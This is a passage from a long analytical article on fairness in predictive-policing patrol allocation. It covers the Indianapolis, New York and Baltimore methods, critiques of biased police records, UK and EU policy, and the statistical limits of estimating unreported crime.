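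A planner who doesn't want to choose between improving the average outcome and improving the worst one can multiply people's outcomes instead of adding them, as *Introducing fairness in Norwegian air ambulance base location planning* explains. Suppose one plan gives two equally large towns a 90% and a 10% chance of timely help, and another gives both 50%. The sums are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25, so the planner would choose the second plan. A plan that gives either town no chance of timely help scores zero, however well it serves the other.

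### Pulling patrols towards population shares

For police patrols, researchers have mostly tried to equalise the treatment of racial groups. The best-known method comes from *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018). Mohler and his co-author Brantingham co-founded the crime-forecasting company PredPol and sat on its board.

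Their forecast is a Hawkes process, a model in which each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. They divided Indianapolis into squares 300 metres wide. The expected crime rate in a square is

rate = background rate + a boost from each recent crime in the square

Each square's background rate depends on its past crime and on how many white, Black and Hispanic people live there. The boost fades with time. Each day, the police would patrol the 50 squares with the highest rates.

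An ordinary model chooses its settings to fit past crimes as closely as possible. Mohler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the measure of fit:

score = fit to past crimes − χ × F

To calculate F, take the share of each racial group living in the day's hotspots, averaged over all days, then square the difference between the shares for each pair of groups and add up the results. If 2% of Black residents and 1% of white residents live in hotspots, that pair adds 0.01², or 0.0001. F is then multiplied by χ (chi), the weight given to fairness. With χ set at 100 million, this pair would take 10,000 off the score. The penalty is zero when every group gets the same amount of patrol per person.

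They fitted the model to crimes from 2012 and tested it on crimes from 2013, separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and vehicle theft. Without the penalty, Black residents got 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents got two to four times as much. With the penalty, patrol was nearly even for robbery and vehicle theft. For assault and burglary, Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35% more than white residents.

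Depending on the type of crime, the penalised model's hotspots contained between 29% and 77% as many recorded crimes as the ordinary model's. They still contained at least six times as many crimes as squares chosen at random.

Mohler and colleagues point out that if crime looks high in minority areas because police made biased arrests there, some of the lost accuracy was never real. But if residents of those areas really are victims more often, the penalty takes protection away from them. Mohler and colleagues don't try to determine which was true in Indianapolis, but the four offences they chose are usually reported by victims, which makes the second possibility hard to dismiss.

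The fairness measure, F, also counts people only where they live. The penalised model moved hotspots towards the city centre, where patrols would presumably meet many people who live elsewhere. If most of the people officers stopped there were Black visitors, F would not reflect that.

The penalty also changes the forecast. To reduce it, the model has to overstate the crime rate in some squares and understate it in others, so a police commander can't tell which differences on the map come from predicted crime and which come from balancing groups. Applying the fairness rule after the forecast avoids this.

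### A limit on who gets stopped

Wheeler's method works in that second way. The department forecasts crime in whatever manner it likes, and a linear programme then picks the hotspots. A linear programme finds the best value of a total, such as crimes covered, while keeping other totals within set limits. In simplified form, Wheeler's programme chooses a fixed number of squares to

maximise the predicted crimes in the chosen squares

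while keeping the expected share of minority residents among the people police stop there below a limit.

Suppose a department wants two hotspots, expects the same number of stops in each, and has four candidates:

| Square | Predicted crimes | Minority share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 95% |
| 2 | 29 | 90% |
| 3 | 28 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 40% |

Without a limit, it would choose squares 1 and 2, which have 59 crimes and an average minority share of 92.5%. With a limit of 80%, it would choose squares 1 and 3, which have 58 crimes. With a limit of 60%, the only pair that qualifies is 3 and 4, which has 38 crimes, about a third fewer than with no limit. Because steps towards equality can reduce the total by such different amounts, a city needs to calculate the reduction on its own map before it sets a limit.

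Wheeler tested the idea on New York, using squares 500 metres wide, 12 years of violent crime data and police records of stops. Minority residents made up about 70% of the city's population and about 90% of the people police stopped. In all but one of the 20 squares with the most violent crime, they made up over 95% of stops. When Wheeler limited that share to 80%, the programme's 20 squares had about 55% as much crime as the original 20.

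That is a large sacrifice, and Wheeler expects full equality with the population to require a similar one in many cities. He thinks the best realistic aim is to guarantee that new hotspot patrols won't make the existing disparity worse. In New York, that would mean a limit of about 90%.

But the 45% is the drop in crimes covered, and patrols prevent only some of the crimes they cover. If the original 20 squares had 1,000 crimes and patrols prevented a tenth of the crime in the squares they covered, they would prevent 100 crimes there and about 55 in the squares chosen under the limit. The limit would then lead to 45 more crimes, rather than 450.

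Wheeler's programme sets an absolute limit, while Mohler and colleagues' penalty allows a model to depart from equality if that improves the fit enough. Wheeler writes in *An example of soft constraints in linear programming* that he expects the two to give very similar results. The difference still matters for a city making a public promise, because it can state a limit of 80% in an ordinance and check it, whereas few residents could say what a χ of 100 million guarantees them.

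Both methods correct for patrols that follow crime. Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez (2021) point out in *Equity in the Police Districting Problem* that ordinary districting can have the same racial effect without any hotspots. If a city draws its sectors so that patrol time is proportional to risk, and risk is highest in minority areas, officers will probably stop and arrest more people there.

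### Baltimore's patrols in six cycles

Barman, Barman and colleagues (2026) built a newer system for Baltimore, FASE (Fairness-Aware Spatiotemporal Event Graph), which combines a forecast, a parity limit and a simulation of what happens next. Two of the four researchers had run the earlier simulation that rebalanced Baltimore's data with artificial records.

The model forecasts crime hour by hour in 25 areas, roughly the city's postal districts. It learned from 139,982 serious crimes recorded between 2017 and 2019. One part is a graph neural network that links areas if they are close together or have similar residents. Another is a Hawkes process like the one in Indianapolis. The final part accounts for the large share of hourly counts, 83%, that are zero.

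A linear programme then divides 60 patrol units among the areas each hour. If r(v) is the predicted risk in area v and p(v) is the number of units there, it aims to

maximise r(1)p(1) + r(2)p(2) + … + r(25)p(25)

under three conditions:

- The units add up to no more than 60.
- No area gets fewer than zero or more than 60.
- The average number of units in the 14 areas with mostly minority residents is within 5% of the average in the other 11.

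The last condition is patrol parity. Barman and colleagues tracked it by dividing the average patrol level in minority areas by the average in other areas. This ratio has to stay between 0.95 and 1.05.

They then simulated six rounds of use. In each round, FASE forecast the last 3,942 hours of the data and assigned the units. The simulation assumed that police would detect this share of the crimes in an area:

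detection rate = 0.30 + 0.60 × units in the area ÷ 60

Police would therefore record 30% of crimes in an area with no patrol and 90% in an area with all 60 units. Barman and colleagues retrained the forecast on those reduced counts and started the next round.

| Cycle | Parity ratio | Detection rate, minority areas | Detection rate, other areas | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.007 | 33.9% | 37.9% | 3.9 |
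| 2 | 0.994 | 34.1% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 34.2% | 37.9% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 1.026 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.019 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1.019 | 34.3% | 37.8% | 3.5 |

Patrol parity held in every cycle, but the detection rate stayed about 3.5 points lower in minority areas. Equal patrol did not lead to equally complete records, even in a simulation where only patrols affected detection.

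### How two areas can satisfy the rule for 25

Barman and colleagues also report a Gini index of about 0.925 for the patrols. The index measures inequality, from zero when every area has the same number of units to nearly one when a single area has them all. They call this extreme concentration and attribute it to maximising coverage with a limited number of units. The conditions in the programme explain it more exactly.

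The limit for a single area is 60 units, which is the whole fleet, so it has no effect. Moving units from a minority area with a moderate forecast to the minority area with the highest forecast raises the total and leaves the average for minority areas unchanged. The same is true among the other 11 areas. The best solution therefore puts all of a group's units in one area.

With exact parity, that means 33.6 units in one minority area and 26.4 in one other area, because 33.6 ÷ 14 and 26.4 ÷ 11 are both 2.4. The remaining 23 areas get nothing that hour. To calculate the Gini index, rank the areas from fewest units to most and give rank i a weight of 2i − 26. The two patrolled areas have ranks 24 and 25, so

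Gini index = (22 × 26.4 + 24 × 33.6) ÷ (25 × 60) = 0.925

This matches the reported figure, and the parity ratio gives a second check. If the best solution always puts as many units as allowed in the group whose top area has the higher risk, the ratio should be either 0.95 or 1.05 every hour. That would give a standard deviation of 0.0495 for the first cycle, where the average is 1.0068, and 0.0426 for the fourth. Barman and colleagues report exactly these values. An average close to 1 therefore seems to come from mixing hours at the lower limit with hours at the upper limit. Barman and colleagues instead attribute the variation from hour to hour to changes in the forecast.

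Barman and colleagues found that the patrolled areas held between 88% and 94% of the predicted risk, which would be surprising if only two of the 25 areas were patrolled. The software may have left tiny fractions of a unit in other areas, which would then count as patrolled, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

The concentration of units also accounts for the gap in detection. The reported rates imply that the patrolled area held about 30% of the crimes in the non-minority group, but only about 12 or 13% of those in the minority group. Crime in minority areas was spread over more places, so sending every unit to one of them missed more of it. Barman and colleagues suggest instead that the non-minority areas do better because they have fewer crimes for the same patrol, but detection in their formula depends on the number of units in an area, not on the number of crimes.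 If every area had 2.4 units, the detection rate would be 32.4% in both groups.

A cap on each area would be easy to add and would probably narrow the gap. ResourceRouter, a patrol program already in use, has a similar limit. As Einarsson and colleagues describe it, the software gives officers a 15-minute timer in each patrol area, then blocks that area for a set time so that they go elsewhere. However, a cap would also reduce detection. In this simulation, spreading the units evenly would close the gap by lowering detection in both groups, from about 34% and 38% to 32.4%.

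The larger problem is that parity between groups doesn't protect areas within a group. FASE still allocates units among minority areas according to recorded crime. If residents of one such area have stopped calling the police, a neighbouring one where people do call can receive all the patrols while the ratio stays close to 1. The penalty in Indianapolis and the limit in New York have the same weakness, so a city that adopts a group rule because it distrusts its records will still rely on them for most of its choices.

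Small decisions about the groups can also affect the allocation. Two of Baltimore's 25 areas had no census data, and Barman and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros, which put both areas in the non-minority group. Leaving them out would move about three of the 60 units to minority areas. Because FASE compares averages per area, an area with hardly any residents also adds as much to its group's entitlement as a crowded one.

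Barman and colleagues did not compare FASE with any baseline, such as a simpler forecast or the same programme without the parity condition, so their results can't show how much that condition reduced performance or whether the complex forecast was worth building. They call FASE a research prototype, and it has not been deployed. Its "true" crimes are also recorded crimes, so the study measured the detection gap against data that was already incomplete.

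### Whether patrol is a benefit or a burden

People rarely object to the benefit of a nearby ambulance, but a patrol car can be a benefit to a shopkeeper who fears robbery and a burden to a teenager in the same street whom officers stop every week. Whoever writes a rule to equalise patrols has to decide whether to treat them as a benefit, a burden or both.

Einarsson and colleagues quote a 2018 review by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found that patrolling hotspots reduces crime in the short term without simply moving it to the surrounding streets. There is also evidence that this benefit is shared unequally. Thacher's *Distribution of Police Protection* (2011) compared every general police jurisdiction in the United States and found that poor and heavily non-white ones employ far fewer officers per crime than wealthy and white ones. That inequality had grown since 1970, but it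 is mainly between jurisdictions. Older studies found little inequality between neighbourhoods within a single city, and a city can only reallocate the officers it has.

Concentrated policing also places a real burden on residents, who can benefit from it and still resent how it is done. According to research cited in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race*, concentrating police at hotspots improves public safety but hasn't made residents feel safer or improved their view of the police.

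If patrol is a benefit, people who face more crime have a claim to more of it. Equal units per incident is then a reasonable standard, if the city can count the incidents. Equal patrol per resident would be hard to defend, because it gives a street with ten robberies the same protection as a street with one. On this view, the Indianapolis penalty harms the people it was meant to help, and patrolling Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as white residents might even be too little.

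If patrol is mainly a burden, equal patrol per resident, or a ceiling like Wheeler's, makes more sense than equal units per incident. Most residents of a high-crime street have done nothing wrong, and their neighbours' crimes are a poor reason to stop them more often. Einarsson and colleagues observe that critics of these systems usually object to unequal patrol, and say they know of none who object to unequal forecasting errors. One would expect this if the critics see patrol as a burden on a neighbourhood.

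FASE's 5% band leaves open whether patrol is a benefit or a burden, because it limits both how much more and how much less patrol minority areas can get. This is reasonable only if the right amount of patrol is the same for both groups. The city needs to set a minimum for each area where patrol is a benefit, and a maximum where it is a burden.

Since it is usually both, a better approach is to set a separate rule for each effect. A city could set a maximum response time for every area and also limit the number of stops in each one. Wheeler's method comes closer to this than the others because its limit applies to stops rather than to the presence of officers. But it limits the minority share of stops, and that share can stay the same when the number of stops, which matters most to residents, falls. In New York, the minority share stayed around 90% while total stops fell sharply. At that share,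 if stops fell from 100,000 to 10,000, minority residents would be stopped 81,000 fewer times, but there would be no improvement under a rule based on shares.

Which officers a district gets, and what they do there, may matter as much as how many it gets. *Police Officer Assignment and Neighborhood Crime*, a study of Chicago, found that experienced officers were better at deterring violent crime and much less likely to use force in comparable circumstances. It estimated that spreading experience equally across districts would cut the city's violent crime by 4.6% and officers' use of force by 10%. These are model predictions, but they suggest that a city can increase the benefit of patrol and reduce its burden at the same time, which it cannot do by dividing up identical units.

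The methods tested in Indianapolis, New York and Baltimore also treat the total amount of patrol as fixed. They always choose 50 squares, 20 squares or locations for 60 units. People who regard patrol as mostly a burden may want less of it everywhere, and dividing the same number of officers more fairly wouldn't give them that.

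## The case against using repaired police records at all

Some critics reject even a fairer way to divide patrols, because they object to relying on the police records or to treating patrols as the solution. They range from lawyers who would restrict the use of records made during periods of unlawful policing to campaigners who would ban crime forecasting altogether.

### Records made during unlawful policing

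The best-known legal argument comes from *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019), which uses "dirty data" to mean police records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful practices. The term covers arrests based on planted evidence, crime figures that commanders deliberately held down, and calls in which someone falsely accused a neighbour.

The usual corrections fail when police records include invented incidents. Dividing a count by the reporting rate assumes that every record stands for a real incident. Suppose a district has 450 incidents, 40% of them are recorded, and officers invent 20 more to meet a quota. The department has 200 records, and dividing by 0.4 gives 500 incidents, so the correction turns 20 false records into 50 extra incidents.

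Removing the errors an analyst can find may not help either. Suppose another district has 500 incidents, residents report 300 of them, and hostile neighbours make 50 groundless complaints. Deleting those complaints cuts the count from 350 to 300, which is further from the true figure of 500.

Richardson and colleagues doubt that software vendors can solve this by removing records known to be bad. Departments have little reason to look for their own misconduct and report it to a vendor. Nobody has a method for spotting misconduct as it happens, so new records may be affected too. Vendors also cannot adjust for incidents that police never recorded.

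They want to restrict or ban the use of records from periods of unlawful policing, though they don't argue that every police record is useless. None of the police reform agreements they studied included such a restriction or ban. They also say that nobody should rely on a forecast in places with proven misconduct without extensive independent auditing.

### How much of this applies to places

Richardson and colleagues looked at 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed forecasting systems around the time of documented police misconduct. In nine, records from the period of misconduct were available to the system. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive.

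The critics' strongest example is Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Most of its inputs came from arrest records, in a city where federal investigators had found racially biased and unconstitutional policing. The list included 398,684 people when the city released it in 2017, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score. More than a third of the people listed had never been arrested or been a victim of crime, yet almost 70% of that group had a high-risk score.

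In New Orleans, the data-mining company Palantir used police records to trace gang connections. Police there had made unlawful stops and arrests between 2005 and 2011, just before the contract began. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the sheriff's office had no forecasting system, but it shared data or police resources with four cities that had used or tested one. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the sheriff's records had entered any of those systems.

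The Chicago and New Orleans cases therefore mainly involve rating people, and an unlawful arrest can directly raise a person's score. The paper's appendix also lists software that forecasts crime by place.

| Department | Place-based software | Period of misconduct | Records used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | RTMDx, 2012 | 2011–2016 | Arrests and other police data |
| Seattle | PredPol, from 2013 | 2009–2011 | Crime data going back to 2008 |
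| New York | HunchLab pilot, 2015 | 2003–2012 | Past crime data |
| Newark | PredPol, date unknown | 2007–2012 | Type, place and time of past crimes |
| Mesa, Maricopa County | PredPol, from 2016 | 2007–2011 and 2014–2017 (sheriff's office) | City crime data, perhaps including the sheriff's |

The link between police misconduct and the data used by the software is clearest in Chicago, where the software used arrests. It is weaker elsewhere, because most of the misconduct involved stops, searches, arrests and force, and an unlawful stop doesn't by itself change the record of a burglary that a householder reported. The makers of PredPol and HunchLab say they don't use arrest data.

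Richardson and colleagues reply that misconduct also affects reports from the public. Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012, and nobody discovered this until 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Whether the software used those records is unknown. In New York, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints. In Maricopa County, the Justice Department found that discriminatory policing had made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes.

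Calls can also reflect callers' prejudices. Richardson and colleagues cite a study of New York's 311 service, which found that quality-of-life complaints rose most in poorer neighbourhoods of colour with the largest influx of white residents. The effect on emergency calls is less clear. The US National Academies' 2018 review of police patrols, which they also cite, treated racial bias in calls for service as an open question.

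The claim that nobody can clean these records holds for only some errors. Analysts can relabel the Los Angeles assaults because officers recorded the incidents. When a commander talked a victim out of making a complaint, there is no record to correct, although a local victim survey could show roughly how many such complaints are missing. A city therefore needs to know how its police broke the rules before it decides which records to discard.

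Harm to residents is also harder to trace from a skewed map than from a skewed list of names. *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (The Markup, 2021) analysed PredPol's forecasts but couldn't establish whether officers had spent their free time on patrol in the forecast areas. The few departments that answered either couldn't recall whether a forecast had led to police action or said that it hadn't led to any arrests.

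### Who decides what the map is for

Some critics would object even to a perfectly corrected map. In the earlier example, each of the two districts had 500 incidents after correction and so received five patrol units. That calculation determines how to split ten units, but it assumes that the city should have ten and that patrol is the service the districts need.

Critics say that technical repair protects those assumptions from debate. Once a department shows that it has removed the bias from its map, a resident who wants fewer patrols seems to be disputing the data rather than a policy. Collecting better data wouldn't resolve this objection. In Chicago, opponents also fought ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire without anyone having to call, and the city announced that it would end the contract by September 2024.

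The fullest evidence on this dispute comes from *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024). Ziosi and Pruss asked 18 people, mostly in the Chicago area, about a crime-forecasting algorithm that University of Chicago researchers had published in 2022. No police department was using it. Its developers had found that when crime rose in wealthier areas, arrests rose there and fell in poorer areas. They took this to mean that police favoured wealthy areas when resources were short, and proposed dividing patrols according to need.

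The people interviewed drew very different conclusions from the same evidence.

| Use of the evidence | Who favoured it | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Researchers and police | A fairer division of patrols |
| Reaffirm | Police and other public employees | More patrols or better software |
| Reject | Some people in every group, most firmly community workers | No forecasting software |
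| Reveal | Researchers and community groups | Independent data on police conduct |
| Reframe | Community groups | Attention to segregation and poverty as causes of crime |
| Repair | Community groups | Investment in neighbourhoods |

The algorithm's developers and community workers meant different things by "over-policed". The developers had found more police attention in wealthy areas, where it was a privilege, while community workers used the word for poor areas, where they saw police presence as a threat. One senior researcher said that poor neighbourhoods were both over-policed and under-policed, since residents facing high levels of violence also asked for more officers.

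One police officer came close to confirming the critics' fear. He denied that police were in Black and Latino neighbourhoods too much, saying, "We're there because the data says that's where we need to be." He also valued the algorithm's open code because it would help the police present themselves as transparent and accountable. But one of the developers did not want police to use the tool directly to allocate patrols.

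Ziosi and Pruss conclude that a response centred on the affected communities would exclude crime-prediction tools. Their interviews show that people can use evidence of bias to defend patrols as easily as to oppose them, but they don't establish how common each view is in Chicago. Ziosi and Pruss approached 62 people to get 18 interviews, several interviewees had never heard of the algorithm, and much of the evidence for the "reaffirm" group comes from one officer.

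In the study, a community worker said that many older Black residents wanted more police because they knew of no other remedy. That may be true of some, but others may know the alternatives and still want an officer nearby. If the decision is political, these residents' preference counts as much as the campaigners', which complicates the study's own argument.

### Withdrawals and bans

Several police departments have stopped using forecasting software, though usually for reasons other than being unable to correct their records. New Orleans cancelled its Palantir contract in 2018 after a public outcry over its secrecy. Chicago ended the Strategic Subject List in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased. Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, citing budget pressure from the pandemic. That year, Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, became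 the first US city to ban predictive policing.

In Britain, Kent Police gave up PredPol because it had been "challenging" to show that the software reduced crime, Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*. Their investigation is mostly about Avon and Somerset Police, which built at least 23 models, many of them to score individuals. Bristol's council stopped using two that rated children's risk of exploitation after staff found vulnerable children missing from the results.

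Those two models became less trustworthy when police stopped using the council's data and relied on their own. The change shows how much police records can miss, but it doesn't support refusing to look for the people they miss.

### Britain's national crime map

The British government is moving in the opposite direction. In August 2025 it announced a crime map for England and Wales that would predict where knife crime and other offences were likely, with £4 million for prototypes and a target of full operation by 2030. The announcement, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, says the system will combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders. The map would therefore use information about people to help predict where crime is likely.

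The project entered its second phase in April 2026. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), the map will show, street by street, where knife crime, theft, crime against shops, anti-social behaviour and violence against women and girls are most common. Pilot schemes will combine the map with policing and community projects, and aim to cut targeted crimes in their areas by 30%, starting with knife crime.

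Neither announcement explains how the map will account for unreported crimes. This matters especially for violence against women, much of which victims never report. A street-level map of recorded cases could reflect where women trust the police enough to come forward as much as where they are in danger.

A separate programme, PoliceAI, has more money but less to do with allocation. The Home Office announced £115 million for it in January 2026. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes a national hub meant to speed up investigations and automate paperwork, which could free 3,000 officers for front-line work. Where those officers would go is a separate decision, which the crime map could influence.

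Civil-rights groups disagree about how much of this to stop. The Open Rights Group's *End Pre-Crime* campaign calls for a ban on crime-predicting technology and asks supporters to press their councils for local bans. It argues that forecasts based on flawed police data will mark over-policed communities as risky and lead to more racist policing. The group belongs to a coalition that arranged public meetings in London, Manchester and Bristol for September and October 2026. The invitation to the first, *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*, urged communities and councils to invest in lasting safety instead of surveillance.

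The human-rights organisation Liberty also calls predictive policing discriminatory, but its petition, *Demand Limits on Police AI*, would allow some systems under strict conditions. Liberty asks for binding rules on the data police can use, independent tests before and during use, an independent regulator, and a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory. A crime map with well-tested corrections might meet Liberty's conditions, but the Open Rights Group would reject it.

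The government's own announcement included a warning from Tracey Burley, chief executive of the charity St Giles, that some communities risked being unfairly profiled. She said technology had to be combined with early help and action on poverty.

### The EU's ban covers people, not places

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person or evaluating their personality to assess or predict their risk of committing a crime. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

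A forecast that a street will have three burglaries next week doesn't assess any person's risk of offending, so it falls outside that wording. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also list place-based crime predictions as out of scope. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the guidelines, the ban can still apply if a system uses location data to profile a person.

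That exception could matter for very small areas. A forecast for a square 250 metres wide reveals little about any one resident. A system that raised someone's risk score because of the building they lived in would be much closer to what the ban covers, even if police displayed the results on a map. Britain is outside the EU, but a city in the EU that built a similar map from the behaviour of known offenders would have to check whether the ban applied.

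The guidelines don't settle the matter for good. They are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points out in *Prohibited practices*, and a court could read Article 5 differently. Enforcement hasn't tested them much either. The ban took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but in early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

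### What a city would do without the records

A city that refuses to use police records still has to draw districts and fill shifts, and it could divide units by population or land area. In the earlier example, when both districts had the same number of units per resident, each unit in one district had twice as many incidents as each unit in the other. Callers in the busier district would wait longer, and they might well be the people the critics want to protect.

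Banning software doesn't remove police records from the decision. Much of a commander's experience comes from the same reports and patrols, and an analyst can draw an ordinary hotspot map from the same database. A published formula at least lets residents see which records the department used. Critics can answer that a commander's hunch carries less authority than a computer's forecast and is easier to challenge, but residents can challenge it only if they know about it.

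Brantingham, one of PredPol's founders, has argued that analysts should work to detect and correct biases in police data instead of rejecting the data out of hand. Richardson and colleagues cite him as an example of misplaced confidence. They accept that holding crime figures down can lead police to provide too little policing, but they consider too much policing of communities of colour a far more serious civil-rights problem.

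Residents have also brought civil-rights complaints about too little policing. In 2011 a neighbourhood association sued Chicago, alleging that the city deployed officers unequally, which led to slow emergency responses and more violent crime in areas with large minority populations. Residents can hardly prove such a claim without records of calls and response times. If a city stopped estimating need, an under-served area would be no better served, and its residents would have less evidence to take to court.

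Most of the critics object to sending patrols based on police records, but they don't want to stop collecting data. Some researchers in the Chicago interviews gathered misconduct records and residents' complaints to study the police, and one used statistics to estimate human-rights violations missing from official data. One community worker compared the present system to a hospital with only an emergency room, and others wanted the money to go to health, income and neighbourhood organisations.

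This answer has a practical advantage that the critics could make more of. If a map overstates crime on a street and the city responds with patrols, residents may face needless stops, which create new records. If the city responds with street lights or a youth club, the mistake wastes some money but produces no arrests. It is therefore easier to justify using imperfect records to allocate services that can't punish anyone. Ziosi and Pruss didn't test whether those services would reduce crime as much as patrols.

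The advantage disappears if police control the service. Chicago said it used the Strategic Subject List partly to offer people help. In 2016 police attempted 1,024 notifications to people at risk and completed 558, but only 26 people came to a meeting. In four gang raids during six months of that year, police arrested 280 people who had scores on the list. A city that wants to use records for support would need to keep the results out of enforcement, and say so in a rule that residents can check.

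Other services would need records too. A city that sends mental-health workers to some calls instead of police has to decide how many to employ and where to base them, and past calls are the obvious evidence. Those calls will understate need wherever people avoid the police. But some people who wouldn't ring the police might ring a health team, and their calls could begin to show the need that police records missed.

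## Can unreported incidents be told apart from incidents that never happened?

A health team would face the same problem as the police, because few calls can mean either few incidents or few people willing to report them. Collecting more records doesn't show which is true. Every correction therefore rests on a fact or an assumption from outside the records, and a city should trust the correction only as much as it trusts that fact or assumption.

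### Why counts alone can't settle it

Statisticians often describe the number of incidents in a month with a Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is L,

chance of exactly n incidents = e^(−L) × L^n ÷ n!

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Suppose each incident has a chance p of reaching the record, whatever happens to the others. The chance of a month with k recorded incidents and j unrecorded ones is then

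e^(−L) × (pL)^k ÷ k! × ((1 − p)L)^j ÷ j!

An analyst sees k but never j, so the chance of k records is the sum of this expression over every possible j. The terms with j in them add up to e^((1 − p)L), which leaves

chance of exactly k records = e^(−pL) × (pL)^k ÷ k!

Recorded counts therefore follow a Poisson distribution too, with a mean of pL, so the two unknowns appear only as a product. A district with an average of 500 incidents a month and a 40% reporting rate has a mean of 200 records, and so does a district with 250 incidents and a rate of 80%. Both have the same chance of producing any given number of records in a month. Ten more years of data would estimate that mean more precisely, but would still fit both districts.

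Recorded counts can distinguish unreported incidents from incidents that never happened if the true number of incidents is the same every month. For example, 500 incidents with 40% recorded and 250 incidents with 80% recorded both average 200 recorded incidents a month, but the counts would typically differ from that average by about 11 in the first case and six in the second. In practice, the number of burglaries in a district changes from month to month, and if that variation is Poisson, the typical difference is about 14 in both cases. Attempts to estimate both the number of incidents and the share recorded from counts date back to 1914, according to *A Graph-Prediction-Based Approach for Debiasing Underreported Data* (Jiang and Xie, 2023). The estimates can jump when the counts change slightly, and they tend to be far too low when few incidents are recorded.

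### Testing the usual assumption about poverty

A victim survey can measure the reporting rate directly. A sensor or an inspection can count incidents whether or not anyone calls. A city with none of these can still partly separate unreported incidents from ones that never happened if it assumes that some factor affects reporting but not crime.

Poverty is the obvious candidate, and a poor one. Suppose a poor district has 20% fewer records per resident than a rich one. The records fit all of these explanations equally well:

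| Crime in the poor district | Reporting rate in the poor district | Records |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% lower | 20% lower |
| 60% higher | 50% lower | 20% lower |
| 20% lower | The same | 20% lower |

An analyst who assumes poverty affects only reporting will choose the top row, while one who assumes it affects only crime will choose the bottom row. Neither can use the records to show the other is wrong. In *Accessing and analysing CSEW data for low-level geographies*, Buil-Gil warns that the neighbourhood conditions linked to unreported crime are sometimes the same ones criminologists use to explain crime.

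The link between poverty and reporting is also too weak to rely on heavily. In *Small Area Estimation in Criminological Research*, Buil Gil (2019) analysed six years of the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which interviewers ask victims whether the police came to know about the crime. In 2016/17, police in England didn't know about 60.8% of the crimes against people in the most deprived areas and 63.0% of those against people in the least deprived. Two years earlier, the share was higher in the most deprived areas, at 62.2% compared with 57.8% in the least deprived. In a later article from the same research, *Measuring the dark figure of crime in geographic areas*, Buil-Gil, Medina Ariza and Shlomo (2021) conclude that more crime goes unreported in both small, deprived cities and wealthy municipalities, so the relationship with deprivation isn't linear.

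In Bogotá, reporting rates don't clearly follow district wealth. Usaquén, one of the wealthiest districts, has the lowest rate. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, is also below the average of about 23%, with a rate of 17%. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that Usaquén's rate may be low partly because it has more burglary and theft, which would mean that the mix of crimes matters more than residents' income.

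A sudden drop in reporting may be easier to separate from a change in crime than the effect of poverty is. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee which found that residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news spread about police violence against an unarmed Black man. If crime stayed level, the drop in calls measures the change in reporting. It doesn't give the reporting rate, because a one-fifth drop in calls could mean that reporting fell from 80% of incidents to 64%, or from 40% to 32%.

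A planner who only has to divide a fixed number of patrols among districts doesn't need to know their actual reporting rates, because the split depends only on the ratio between those rates.

### Why a robbery isn't like a pothole

Researchers in New York used repeat reports to measure how readily residents reported damaged trees. This was possible because a broken tree stays broken, so many passers-by can see it. A robbery, however, may be over in two minutes, leaving nothing for later passers-by to see. According to Buil Gil, victims reported roughly 64% of the crimes known to police in England and Wales, and other people reported about 32%.

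If callers act independently, several calls about the same crime give some information about how often crimes go unreported. But suppose half of robberies happen in front of a crowd and half in empty streets. Nearly all the repeat calls would come from the crowded half, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often people robbed in empty streets don't call.

### The Bogotá simulation

When the true number of crimes is unknown, researchers can simulate a city in which it is known. Akpinar and colleagues based theirs on a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which questioned about 10,000 people in the city's 19 urban districts about the first half of 2014. The share who had been victims of crime ranged from 5% in Suba to 18% in Usaquén. The share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% in Usaquén to 33% in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

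They then built the data and tested the forecasts in these steps:

1. Generate crimes over 2,190 days, letting each crime trigger others nearby soon afterwards.
2. Keep as many crimes in each district as its population and victimisation rate imply. These are the true crimes.
3. Keep a random share of the true crimes in each district, equal to its reporting rate. These are the reported crimes.
4. Ignore the first 500 days, while the process settles down, and train the forecasts on the next 1,500.
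5. Forecast each of the following 189 days, mark the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, and compare them with the true hotspots.

They repeated this 50 times with new random crimes. One forecast came from a Hawkes process, the kind of model tested in Indianapolis. The other was an average of each square's own past counts, weighted toward recent days.

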